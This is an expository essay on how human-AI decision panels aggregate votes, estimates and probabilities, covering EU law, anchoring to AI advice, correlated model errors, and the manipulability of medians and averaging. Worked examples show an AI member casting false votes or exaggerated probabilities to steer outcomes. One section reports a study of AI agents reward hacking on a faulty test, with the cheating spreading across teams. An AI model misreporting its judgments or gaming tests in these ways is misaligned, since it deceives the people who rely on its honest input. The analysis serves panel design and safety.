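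These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

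Article 14 covers an AI member only if its use counts as high-risk. An AI member that helps choose job applicants would probably qualify, but one that votes on a company's acquisitions probably would not. The device panel is less clear, because an AI system that judges medical devices is not itself part of one.

Where the article does apply, it does not specify how a panel should use the power to disregard an AI system. If the four humans in the opening case jointly set aside the AI member's ballot, the votes on both premises would tie and the panel would refuse the device. But if any one human could set the ballot aside after the count, one person could control the outcome without casting a false vote. With the panel's original ballots, H3, who opposes approval, could block it by striking out the AI member's "yes" on safety. A panel can limit this by letting only a majority of the humans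 set the ballot aside, or by making them decide whether to do so before they see it.

The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies human consent with *k* = 2 to a factual premise, the identification itself.

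Data protection law can depend on whether a human really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores, in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a human at the end of the process was therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22.

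The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a panel vote. It also protects only individuals, so a job applicant could invoke it but a company that makes medical devices could not. An AI member seems far from SCHUFA's position if it has one vote among five and the humans often outvote it. It is much closer if it alone decides the factual premise that determines the outcome, because the humans then only apply the connection rule to its answer.

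## AI influence before the vote and the make-up of the panel

The humans on the device panel hold four of the five votes, but they can still leave the decision to the AI member if they adopt its answers before voting, and sometimes one human doing so is enough. On the original ballots, the premise-based procedure approves the device, although the AI member considers it safe but ineffective. If the AI member announces this view before the vote and H3 adopts it, effectiveness fails by three votes to two, safety passes by four to one, and the panel refuses the device as ineffective. The panel's judgment set is then the same as the AI member's. The result is the same if H1 or H2 copies the AI member instead.

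The AI member has obtained the outcome it favours without casting a false vote. This does not violate the conditions on human authority, because they apply only to the humans' ballots and not to how the humans arrived at them.

### The jury theorem and independent errors

Copying also affects how often the panel is right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, larger panels of better-than-chance members are more reliable if the members' errors are independent. Errors are independent if, whatever the true answer is, learning that one member is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

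If each member judges independently and is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. Larger panels do better because members outvote one another's mistakes. If eight of the nine copy the ninth, they repeat that member's mistakes and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

Partial copying has intermediate effects. Suppose each of the four humans on the device panel forms an independent view on safety that is right 70% of the time, then, with probability π, replaces it with the AI member's answer. The AI member also votes, and the table gives the chance that the majority of the five is right.

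| AI member's accuracy | π = 0 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 79% | 73% | 70% |
| 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Copying an AI member that is no better than the humans makes the panel worse, while copying a much better one slightly improves it. However accurate the AI member is, copying makes its mistakes harder to correct. When the AI member is wrong, the panel is wrong 35% of the time without copying and 87% of the time if π is 0.5. At that level, the AI member determines an average of three of the five votes: its own and two of the humans'.

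Agreement among the members also becomes weaker evidence. If all five are right 70% of the time and judge independently, they agree in 17% of cases, and their unanimous answer is right 99% of the time. If the humans copy the AI member half the time, the panel is unanimous in 42% of cases but right in only 87% of those. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that someone who sees only the votes can't tell a unanimous panel that is right from one that is wrong. They also show that disagreement is normal in a good panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two advisers vote against the majority 61% of the time.

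### A worst-case model of copying

Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (2026), analyse copying when there may be more than two options, such as several possible diagnoses. Their model works as follows:

1. Each human privately chooses the option they consider most plausible.
2. The AI system reveals its own choice.
3. Each human switches to the AI's choice with probability π and otherwise keeps their own.
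4. The option with the most human votes wins. The AI system itself does not vote.

The model makes three assumptions. The humans' private choices must be independent once the true answer is fixed. On average, the humans must also favour the truth: their average probability of choosing it exceeds their average probability of choosing any given wrong option by at least Δp. Finally, copying must be limited:

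π < Δp/(1 + Δp).

This limit comes from the case where the AI backs a wrong option. Humans who copy the AI give that option an expected share π of the votes, while those who keep their own choices give the correct option a lead of at least (1 − π)Δp. The correct option stays ahead on average if (1 − π)Δp is greater than π, which rearranges to the condition above. If Δp is 0.3, π must be below about 0.23.

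With *n* humans, *m* options and an AI that is right with probability *r*, the chance that the truth wins is at least

*r*[1 − (*m* − 1)exp(−*n*Δp²(1 − π)²/2)] + (1 − *r*)[1 − (*m* − 1)exp(−*n*(Δp(1 − π) − π)²/2)].

The first part covers cases where the AI is right, and the second covers cases where it is wrong. Karge and colleagues give an example with 50 humans, three options, Δp = 0.3, an AI that is right only 20% of the time and π = 0.1. The guaranteed chance of a correct result is 0.1585, compared with 0.7892 under the same formula without copying.

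Both figures are lower bounds, and the actual chance can be much higher. For example, suppose each human privately chooses the truth with probability 0.53 and each wrong option with probability 0.23. The panel is then right about 99% of the time without the AI and more than 90% of the time with it. The bound is even less informative for a small panel. Four humans who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question have a 65% chance of producing a correct majority, but the formula guarantees only 27%, even with no copying.

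The guarantee also falls as π rises when the AI is always right, from 0.79 to 0.68 in the example. Karge and colleagues explain that the derivation allows for an AI that endorses all the wrong options along with the right one, so copying it makes the right option harder to tell from the wrong ones. A falling guarantee therefore does not show that AI advice harms a panel.

Their second paper, *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, proves a sharper theorem for an AI that names a single option. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its errors fall equally on the two wrong options and π is 0.05, the guarantee rises from 0.7892 to 0.8268. In the earlier example with the poor AI, again with evenly divided errors, the new theorem guarantees 0.47 instead of 0.1585. So AI influence can raise or lower the guarantee, depending on how good the AI is.

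Both theorems assume that people copy at random, with the same probability whether the advice is right or wrong. People who can recognize bad advice would do better than the model predicts.

### How far people follow AI advice

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a figure or answer seen earlier. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathology experts who assessed cases, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final assessment. On average they moved about halfway (0.51) from their first estimate to the AI's, and anchoring was stronger under time pressure. This figure is not an estimate of π, because moving halfway towards a number is different from adopting a yes-or-no answer half the time, but it shows that experts can give an AI system's view about as much weight as their own.

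In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), an anchor also influenced people's estimates more when they saw it before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. The average distance between their estimate and the anchor was 51% of the distance between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. The effect does not depend on the anchor being useful advice.

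AI advice can also make people answer questions they would otherwise leave open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who were not paid for accuracy withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for correct answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%, although it also made them more likely to override the advice. In a panel that consults its AI member only on questions the humans leave open, humans who have already seen the AI's analysis may leave few questions open, and some of their answers may repeat the AI's.

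It is harder to establish whether people copy selectively. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the suggestions were correct and did not change significantly where the AI was wrong. People learned from good suggestions but did not become reliably better at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the main purpose of a human majority.

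### Several AI members may amount to one

Seating several AI systems on a panel reduces its dependence on any one of them only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that 100 human annotators chose most often.

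The nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent within each level of difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; with independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

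Kohli summarizes this with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they provide about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes' worth of information. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. Exact copies have a correlation of 1 and are always worth one vote.

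Choosing models from different developers did not solve the problem. With the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93, and in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

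These are older models. Answers were scored against the most common human reading of sentences that were sometimes ambiguous, so some shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli also found effective numbers between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other datasets, including one with fixed correct answers. Estimates for groups of ten human annotators were higher, from 4.0 to 5.8 on the three sentence datasets.

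Other studies have made better use of several models by not giving each one an equal vote. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. Their method keeps each model's full distribution over the possible answers and estimates the model's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. The method was right 76.9% of the time, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to forecast events and used past questions to train two methods of weighting their forecasts. Both methods predicted later events more accurately than any single model or a simple average. Differences between models can therefore contain useful information, which a panel may waste if it counts one vote per model.

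### How accurate mixed groups are

Humans may add more variety than another AI system would. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or altered, a task people had already done. They measured how closely two judges matched in which headlines they got right and wrong, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.387 between humans and 0.855 between models.

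They then averaged the judgments of groups of eight:

| Group of eight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans | 61.1% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% |
| Humans and randomly chosen models | 64.1% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% |
| Humans and models with the best benchmark scores | 67.8% |

The average human was right 55% of the time, less often than the average model, but replacing some of the best models with humans still improved the group. Adding models to a group of the best ones eventually lowered its accuracy, because the added models were weaker and made similar mistakes. With weights fitted to each type of headline, the mixed group reached 81.3% accuracy and the best models alone reached 75.2%. A panel would need many past cases with known answers to fit such weights.

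In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments on human-AI combinations. As Karge and colleagues summarize it, the combinations often did better than humans alone, but on average they did not do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results were particularly weak for decision-making. The meta-analysis covered earlier AI systems and many arrangements in which the AI advised a person, so it doesn't directly measure how well a voting panel works.

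More recent work found similar results when the AI is much stronger than the humans. Xu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini on knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and choosing between its answer and the humans' according to their confidence raised this only to 69.3%. The humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably indicate which ones.

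*The hybrid confirmation tree* uses existing data on skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasts and criminal rearrest to test a rule equivalent to a majority vote of two people and an AI. On all six datasets, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the AI alone. In five of the six, the humans' judgments resembled one another more than they resembled the AI's. Where the AI alone is more accurate, a panel that keeps a human majority gives up some accuracy for other reasons, such as accountability.

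### When AI members see one another's work

AI members can influence each other as well as the human members. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they could also submit code that didn't cheat or report the fault.

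In one experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. When agents worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

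Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming, so the percentages do not predict how AI members would vote on a medical device. But the experiments show that two AIs can behave well when tested separately and fail together once one sees the other's work. They also suggest that a panel should be careful about which past decisions it shows an AI member. If the panel accepted an earlier ballot that relied on an improper shortcut, another AI member might treat that as permission to do the same.

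The experiments support starting each case in a new session. When the same conversation continued to a new problem, the cheating rate on that problem was 70% after an accepted cheat and 32% when the first problem had come without any record of teammates' work. When a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%.

### Who speaks first

If the AI member speaks first, the humans may never form views of their own. Karge and colleagues call this *AI-first* assistance, in contrast to *AI-follow* assistance, in which people make a preliminary judgment before seeing the AI's. A panel could adopt the second arrangement as follows:

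1. Every member, including the AI, submits a sealed ballot on each question, with reasons.
2. The panel opens all the ballots together and discusses them.
3. The humans may revise their answers, but the AI member's ballot stays fixed.
4. The panel applies its voting rule to the final ballots and keeps both sets on record.

Step 3 treats the AI member differently because the opened ballots would show it exactly when a false vote could change the outcome. Keeping its ballot unchanged may reduce accuracy somewhat. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. A panel that wants this benefit could run the system a second time and use the new answer as advice without counting it. The humans could still misreport in the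 final round, so a panel more worried about strategic voting than about missed evidence should count the sealed ballots.

Counting the sealed ballots also keeps the humans' judgments more independent, but it ignores anything they learn from the discussion. The humans should be able to change their votes if the AI member has found, say, a failed trial on page 900 of the file, but they have less reason to do so if it has offered only a verdict. The panel could therefore reveal the AI member's evidence first and its verdict only after the humans have voted again.

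Sealed ballots offer little protection against AI influence if an AI system wrote the papers that everyone read before the first vote, because the humans all relied on the same summary, with the same omissions. This could happen on a board like Samruk-Kazyna's, where the AI member also analyses internal documents. At least some of the humans should work from the original file, although this takes time.

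### How many AI members to seat

Suppose again that four humans are each right 70% of the time and an AI member is right 80% of the time, and that the panel can add two members. The table compares three ways of filling these two places and assumes that errors are independent except between copies.

| Panel | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Four humans and one AI member | 86% |
| The same panel and two copies of the AI member | 84% |
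| The same panel and two more humans | 89% |
| The same panel and two other AI members, each right 80% of the time | 92% |

Two copies add no information but triple the AI system's votes, so the panel does slightly worse. Its answer also wins unless all four humans oppose it. Two AI members with independent errors would be the best addition, but Kohli's results suggest that such systems may be hard to find. With real systems, the result could fall anywhere between the second and last rows of the table.

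The fact that a system comes from a different developer is therefore weak evidence that it will add anything. The panel should compare the candidates' errors on questions like its own and prefer a system that is right where the present members are wrong. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. It also reports that deliberation improved accuracy among different models but not among instances of the same model.

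If the panel is unsure whether its AI members are independent, it can give them one joint vote, decided by their majority. In the example, three AI members with a joint vote would make the panel right 86% of the time if they were copies and 89% if they were independent. The panel gives up part of the possible gain but avoids the loss from duplicates. On linked questions, however, the AI members' majority can be inconsistent, just like the full panel's. To avoid this, they could vote jointly on the premises and derive the rest of their ballot from the connection rule.

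### Who may add an AI member

Whoever appoints the panel's members can change its result. On the original ballots, the panel refuses the device by three votes to two if it votes only on the conclusion. A chair who wants an approval could add two AI systems that favour it and win by four to three. The premise-based procedure approves the device, but a chair who wants a refusal would need to add only one copy of the current AI member. The vote on effectiveness would then tie at three to three, which fails if ties count as "no". Under the same tie rule, removing the AI member would also lead to a refusal, because the vote on safety would tie at two to two.

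Computer scientists call this kind of interference *control*. It means changing who votes or what they vote on, rather than submitting a false ballot as a member might. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues have studied control by adding, deleting or replacing judges. De Haan analyses a related case, where an outsider adds or deletes questions under the Kemeny rule. Both forms matter on a mixed panel if the same office configures the AI system and prepares the agenda.

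Control by adding judges is easier with AI members than with people. A chair looking for sympathetic members has to guess how a human expert will vote, but can run an AI system on the actual file before deciding whether to seat it. Ten available systems allow 1,024 different selections, and once the systems have answered, a computer can check every selection. The chair might also get a different ballot from the same system by rewording its instructions.

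A panel can prevent most of this by fixing its membership before it receives an application and allowing no changes until it has decided the case. The body that appoints the human members should also approve each AI member, including the model version and its instructions. Replacing the underlying model should require the same approval as replacing a person, even if the seat keeps its name. Otherwise a supplier could change a member of the panel through a routine software update.

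Giving the AI members a single joint vote on the panel limits the damage if these rules fail. If the panel has one AI member, adding copies of it would change nothing. Adding different systems could still reverse the joint vote, but that would change only one vote.

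## Panels that give estimates and probabilities

A yes-or-no vote hides how sure a member is. If one member thinks the device is probably safe and another is certain of it, the panel counts two equal votes. Asking for numbers keeps this information and prevents some of the contradictions that voting produces. A panel can average its members' probabilities and stay coherent, but estimates of linked quantities can still contradict each other, and a member who may report any number can exaggerate.

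### Estimates that do not fit together

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and GDP. All three accept that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
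| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| **Median** | **106** | **26** | **2,900** |
| **Average** | **103** | **30** | **about 3,016** |

Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median productivity and employment estimates imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The average productivity and employment estimates imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

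The medians are inconsistent because expert 3 supplies the median for both productivity and employment, but expert 1 supplies it for GDP. The averages are inconsistent because the experts who expect higher productivity also expect lower employment, which makes the average of the three products smaller than the product of the two averages. If the quantities were added instead of multiplied, the averages would be consistent, but the medians could still be inconsistent. Suppose three members estimate the purchase price and running costs of a device, in thousands of euros, at 10 and 60, 20 and 20, and 60 and 10. The two medians are both 20 and add up to 40, but the median total is 70.

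### Three theorems on linked estimates

Dietrich and List call a set of questions *non-simple* if three or more answers can be inconsistent together, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The figures 106 thousand, 26 million and 2,900 billion are inconsistent in this way, so the economic questions are non-simple. This extends the test for minimal inconsistent sets from votes to numbers.

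Their first theorem states that no rule for non-simple questions can satisfy six conditions together. Four carry over from yes-or-no judgments: *universality* (the earlier universal domain), *collective rationality*, *anonymity* and *issuewise independence*, which requires the panel to settle each quantity from the members' estimates of that quantity alone. The theorem adds two more:

- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the panel splits into two camps, each with its own full set of estimates, and one camp's set prevails, that camp would also prevail if the two camps exchanged sets.

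- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a member switches to the panel's estimates, the panel's estimates stay the same.

The familiar rules violate different conditions when the questions are non-simple.

| Rule | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|
| Median of each quantity | collective rationality |
| Average of each quantity | collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Consistent set of estimates closest to the members' | issuewise independence |
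| One member's estimates | anonymity |

Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity because changing any one report changes the average. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15. If a member then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15, so the member no longer agrees with the panel.

A member can *manipulate* the panel's estimate if it differs from the member's own and a false report would move it toward the member's own. In the second theorem, Dietrich and List prove that a rule with universality can be manipulated unless it satisfies both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

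The third theorem follows from the other two. For non-simple questions, every rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality is manipulable. If a panel gives up issuewise independence, some member will sometimes gain influence over one estimate by misreporting another, even though it seems reasonable to let the estimates of productivity and employment affect the estimate of GDP.

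### The median and the average

On a single question, the median resists manipulation better than the average, which one member can shift by exaggerating. Suppose four humans estimate a device's failure rate at 2%, 3%, 4% and 6%, and the AI member believes it is 5%. Both the median and the average are 4%. If the AI member reports 10% instead, the average rises to the 5% it believes, but the median stays at 4%. The AI member could change the median only by reporting less than 4%, which would move the median further from 5%.

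This protection assumes that the AI member aims to bring the panel's figure close to its own estimate. A member that aims for a high figure regardless of the evidence can still raise the median, but never past the next human estimate. If the humans report 2%, 3%, 5% and 6% and the AI member's true estimate is 4%, reporting 10% instead raises the median from 4% to 5%. Reporting 100% would also raise the median only to 5%, but it would raise the average from 4% to about 23%.

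The median has other advantages. Dietrich and List point out that, on a panel with an odd number of members, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. It also works on scales such as "unlikely, even, likely", where an average has no meaning. Even with numbers, the average can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, experts' average rating of an earthquake's severity can depend on whether they use a linear or a logarithmic scale.

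A panel that considers one kind of error worse than another can use a rank other than the median, such as the second-highest of five estimates of a failure rate. Such *quantile rules* are also non-manipulable, but they are not pairwise neutral and, like the median, can produce inconsistent estimates on linked questions.

The median's inconsistency could disappear in a very large group. Dietrich and List prove a version of the jury theorem that assumes members' errors are independent and each member has more than a 50% chance of not overestimating a quantity and more than a 50% chance of not underestimating it. As the group grows, the medians then converge on the true values, which are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and a board of eight would be too small to rely on the result even if they held.

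### Two ways to repair the median

A panel can take medians only for the premises and calculate everything else from them. Its estimates are then always consistent, and no member can manipulate the estimate of a premise. But the result depends on which quantities the panel treats as premises, as the experts' figures show.

| Quantities settled by median | Calculated quantity |
|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | GDP of 2,756 billion euros |
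| GDP and employment | productivity of about 111,500 euros |
| GDP and productivity | employment of about 27.4 million |

Sometimes there is a natural choice, because one quantity is plainly a function of the others. Dietrich and List doubt that there is always a natural choice in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

Members can also manipulate the calculated quantity. Suppose expert 1 is the AI member and cares mainly about GDP, which it puts at 2,900 billion. If the panel uses the median estimates of productivity and employment and the AI member reports honestly, the calculated GDP is 2,756 billion. If the AI member instead reports employment of 27.36 million, rather than the 25 million it believes, its report becomes the median and the calculated GDP rises to 2,900 billion. The panel's employment estimate is then further from what the AI member believes, just as a false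 vote on safety could block the device but leave the panel with a false finding.

The other repair requires the members' estimates to be *comonotonic*, meaning that for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. One member is then in the middle on every question, so the medians are that member's own consistent estimates. The three experts' estimates are not comonotonic, because expert 2 gives the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment.

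A panel cannot impose this pattern without rejecting honest reports that break it. The pattern also depends on how the panel words its questions, since replacing "failure rate" with "success rate" reverses the order of the estimates on that question. For the median, a weaker condition is enough. It must be possible to put the members in a single order so that, on each question, their estimates either steadily rise or steadily fall. This is the numerical version of unidimensional alignment, and an AI member that weighs the evidence differently from the other members can break it just as easily.

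### Averaging probabilities

Averaging suits probabilities better than it suits GDP estimates. If each "yes" on the device panel's original ballots counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are 0.6 for effectiveness, 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for approval. These averages are coherent because they fit a 40% chance that the device is both effective and safe, and a 20% chance each that it is only effective, only safe, or neither.

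Averaging the members' probabilities always gives consistent probabilities, because the laws of probability connect the numbers through sums, and averaging preserves sums. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this method *linear pooling* and allow members to have different weights. But the weights must be the same for every question, so a panel can't give its AI member more weight on safety than on approval without risking inconsistency. Suppose a human is certain the device is both effective and safe, and the AI member is certain it is effective but unsafe. If the panel follows the AI member on safety and the human on whether the device has both qualities, it gives "safe" a probability of 0 and "effective and safe" a probability of 1.

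Averaging can also make two qualities appear related when every member considers them independent. Suppose one member gives a device a 0.9 probability of being effective and a 0.1 probability of being safe, another gives the reverse, and both consider the two qualities independent. Each then gives a probability of 0.09 that the device is both. The averages are 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.5 for safety and 0.09 for both, but if the qualities were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The averages are coherent, but they imply that effectiveness is evidence against safety.

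#### The gain from exaggerating

Suppose each of the four humans gives the device a 0.4 probability of being both effective and safe, while the AI member's actual estimate is 0.6. If the AI member reports 0.6, the panel's average is 0.44. If it reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.52, which is closer to its actual estimate. If the panel approves any device with a probability above 0.5, the exaggeration changes the decision from rejection to approval.

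An AI member willing to report 0 or 1 can decide every case in which the humans' average is between 0.375 and 0.625. It only has to guess whether the others will fall above or below its own view. The humans can exaggerate in response. If each of them reports 0.25, the average returns to 0.4, the value they believe, but all five members have then submitted false numbers. The median of the honest reports would already have been 0.4.

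### Why no good rule prevents manipulation

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that changing the formula will not help. Except in trivial cases, no rule for combining probabilities satisfies all three of these conditions:

- *Non-manipulability*: no member can move the panel's probability for any proposition towards its own by misreporting.
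- *Consensus preservation*: if all members have the same probabilities, the panel adopts them.
- *Non-dictatorship*: the panel does not always copy the same member.

The trivial cases are those with only one proposition and its negation. There the panel can use the median. In all other cases, the theorem assumes that the panel assigns a probability to every logical combination of its propositions. The proof has four steps:

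1. As with votes, a non-manipulable rule must settle each proposition separately, using only the members' probabilities for that proposition.
2. As with estimates, it must also satisfy reinforcement monotonicity, so the panel's probability stays the same when a member switches to it.
3. A classic theorem by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway states that the only coherent rules that satisfy the first requirement and preserve unanimous zeros are weighted averages.
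4. If more than one member has positive weight, a member's switch to the average moves the average. So one member must have all the weight.

On such an agenda, respecting consensus and treating each proposition separately leads to a dictatorship if panel members give yes-or-no judgments, but to averaging if they give probabilities. Averaging is democratic, but members can still manipulate the result by exaggerating their probabilities.

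The device panel can avoid the theorem's result if it asks for only three probabilities, one each for effectiveness, safety and both together. It could then adopt the lowest probability that any member reports for each. A short calculation confirms that these minimums are always coherent. A member that thinks a minimum is too low cannot raise it, because another member's report set it. This is the unanimity rule applied to probabilities, so any member can veto a higher figure.

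Dietrich and List mention a partial solution that treats members more evenly. The panel takes the median of its members' probabilities for each premise, assumes that the premises are independent, and multiplies to get the remaining probabilities. Members can still manipulate the panel's probability for the conclusion, though not those for the premises.

### Turning probabilities back into verdicts

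Most panels eventually have to say yes or no. Accepting every proposition whose probability exceeds a threshold is the obvious method, but it can bring back the contradiction that averaging removed. If the device panel's probabilities are 0.6 that the device is effective, 0.6 that it is safe and 0.4 that it should be approved, then with a threshold of one half the panel finds the device effective and safe but refuses it.

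Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, relate this to the *lottery paradox*. Someone who knows that one of a million tickets will win can be 99.9999% sure that any given ticket will lose. But believing this of every ticket implies that no ticket will win, which is false. They prove that, except in limiting cases, no method of turning probabilities into beliefs can meet four conditions at once: work for all coherent probabilities, yield consistent and complete beliefs, judge each proposition by its own probability alone, and leave certainties unchanged.

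A higher threshold can prevent the contradiction on a particular agenda. On the device agenda, any threshold of two thirds or more is enough if a probability must exceed it. If effectiveness and safety each have a probability above two thirds, each fails with a probability below one third, so the probability that at least one fails is below two thirds. The panel then can't also accept that it should refuse the device. But it may be left without a decision. If the two premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, a panel with a two-thirds threshold would find the device effective and safe, but the probability of both is 0.64, which is too low for approval and too high for refusal.

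The problem remains when a rule turns the members' probabilities directly into the panel's yes-or-no beliefs, without averaging them first. Wang and Kim (2023) show in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* that, on path-connected agendas that also meet a technical condition, such a rule must be an oligarchy if it treats each proposition separately, respects unanimous certainty and has the panel accept whatever follows from its beliefs. The panel then believes a proposition only when every oligarch gives it a probability of exactly 1.

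Applying a threshold to only some of the propositions is safer. A panel that must give the manufacturer reasons can apply it to effectiveness and safety, then derive the decision from those two judgments. In this case, that means approving a device that the panel considers more likely than not to lack one of the two qualities. If the panel only has to act, it can instead apply the threshold to the conclusion and set it by weighing the harms of the possible mistakes. For example, if approving a bad device does four times as much harm as refusing a good one, the panel should approve only when the probability that the device is good exceeds 0.8.

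### Averaging before or after an update

Averaging, like majority voting, can fail to be dynamically rational, meaning that the panel's judgment can depend on whether its members update on new evidence before or after the panel combines their views. Suppose a panel of one human and one AI member awaits a laboratory test of a device. The human expects a clean result with probability 0.8 and, given that result, would consider the device safe with probability 0.5. For the AI member, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The result is clean. If the members update first and the panel then averages their probabilities, it gets 0.7. If the panel averages first and then updates, it gets 0.58, because this order gives more weight to the member who expected the result. With a threshold of 0.6, the panel would judge the device safe only if the members update first.

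Dietrich and List warn in their 2014 survey that someone could exploit this by choosing when to release information. A company could publish a test result just before the panel combines its opinions, or hold it back until afterwards.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consensus in Motion* that averaging avoids the problem if the members already agree on the probability of whatever they learn. In their example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers. When they learn that the claim about ageing is true, the group's probability that the country needs the policies becomes about 0.67, whether the members update before or after averaging. They then learn that tax revenue is insufficient, a claim whose probability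 they had also agreed on, and the group's probability becomes 0.75, again in either order. This condition is hard to meet because a panel usually orders a test on a question that divides its members.

#### Multiplying instead of averaging

*Geometric pooling* gives the same result in either order whenever all members receive the same evidence. Each member has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For each possible state of the world, the panel raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they sum to 1 across all the states. In the laboratory case, equal weights give a probability of 0.75 for safety in both orders. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak argued for this method in *Groupthink*, and *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends it for combining probability distributions from language models.

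However, geometric pooling makes exaggeration more effective than ordinary averaging does. With the four humans at 0.4, an AI member that believes 0.6 can bring the geometric result to 0.6 by reporting about 0.975, whereas even a report of 1.0 raises the ordinary average only to 0.52. A report of exactly 0 or 1 would override everyone else, so the method normally excludes such reports. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) uses an impossibility result about trading algorithms to derive a general one about the manipulability of such pools.

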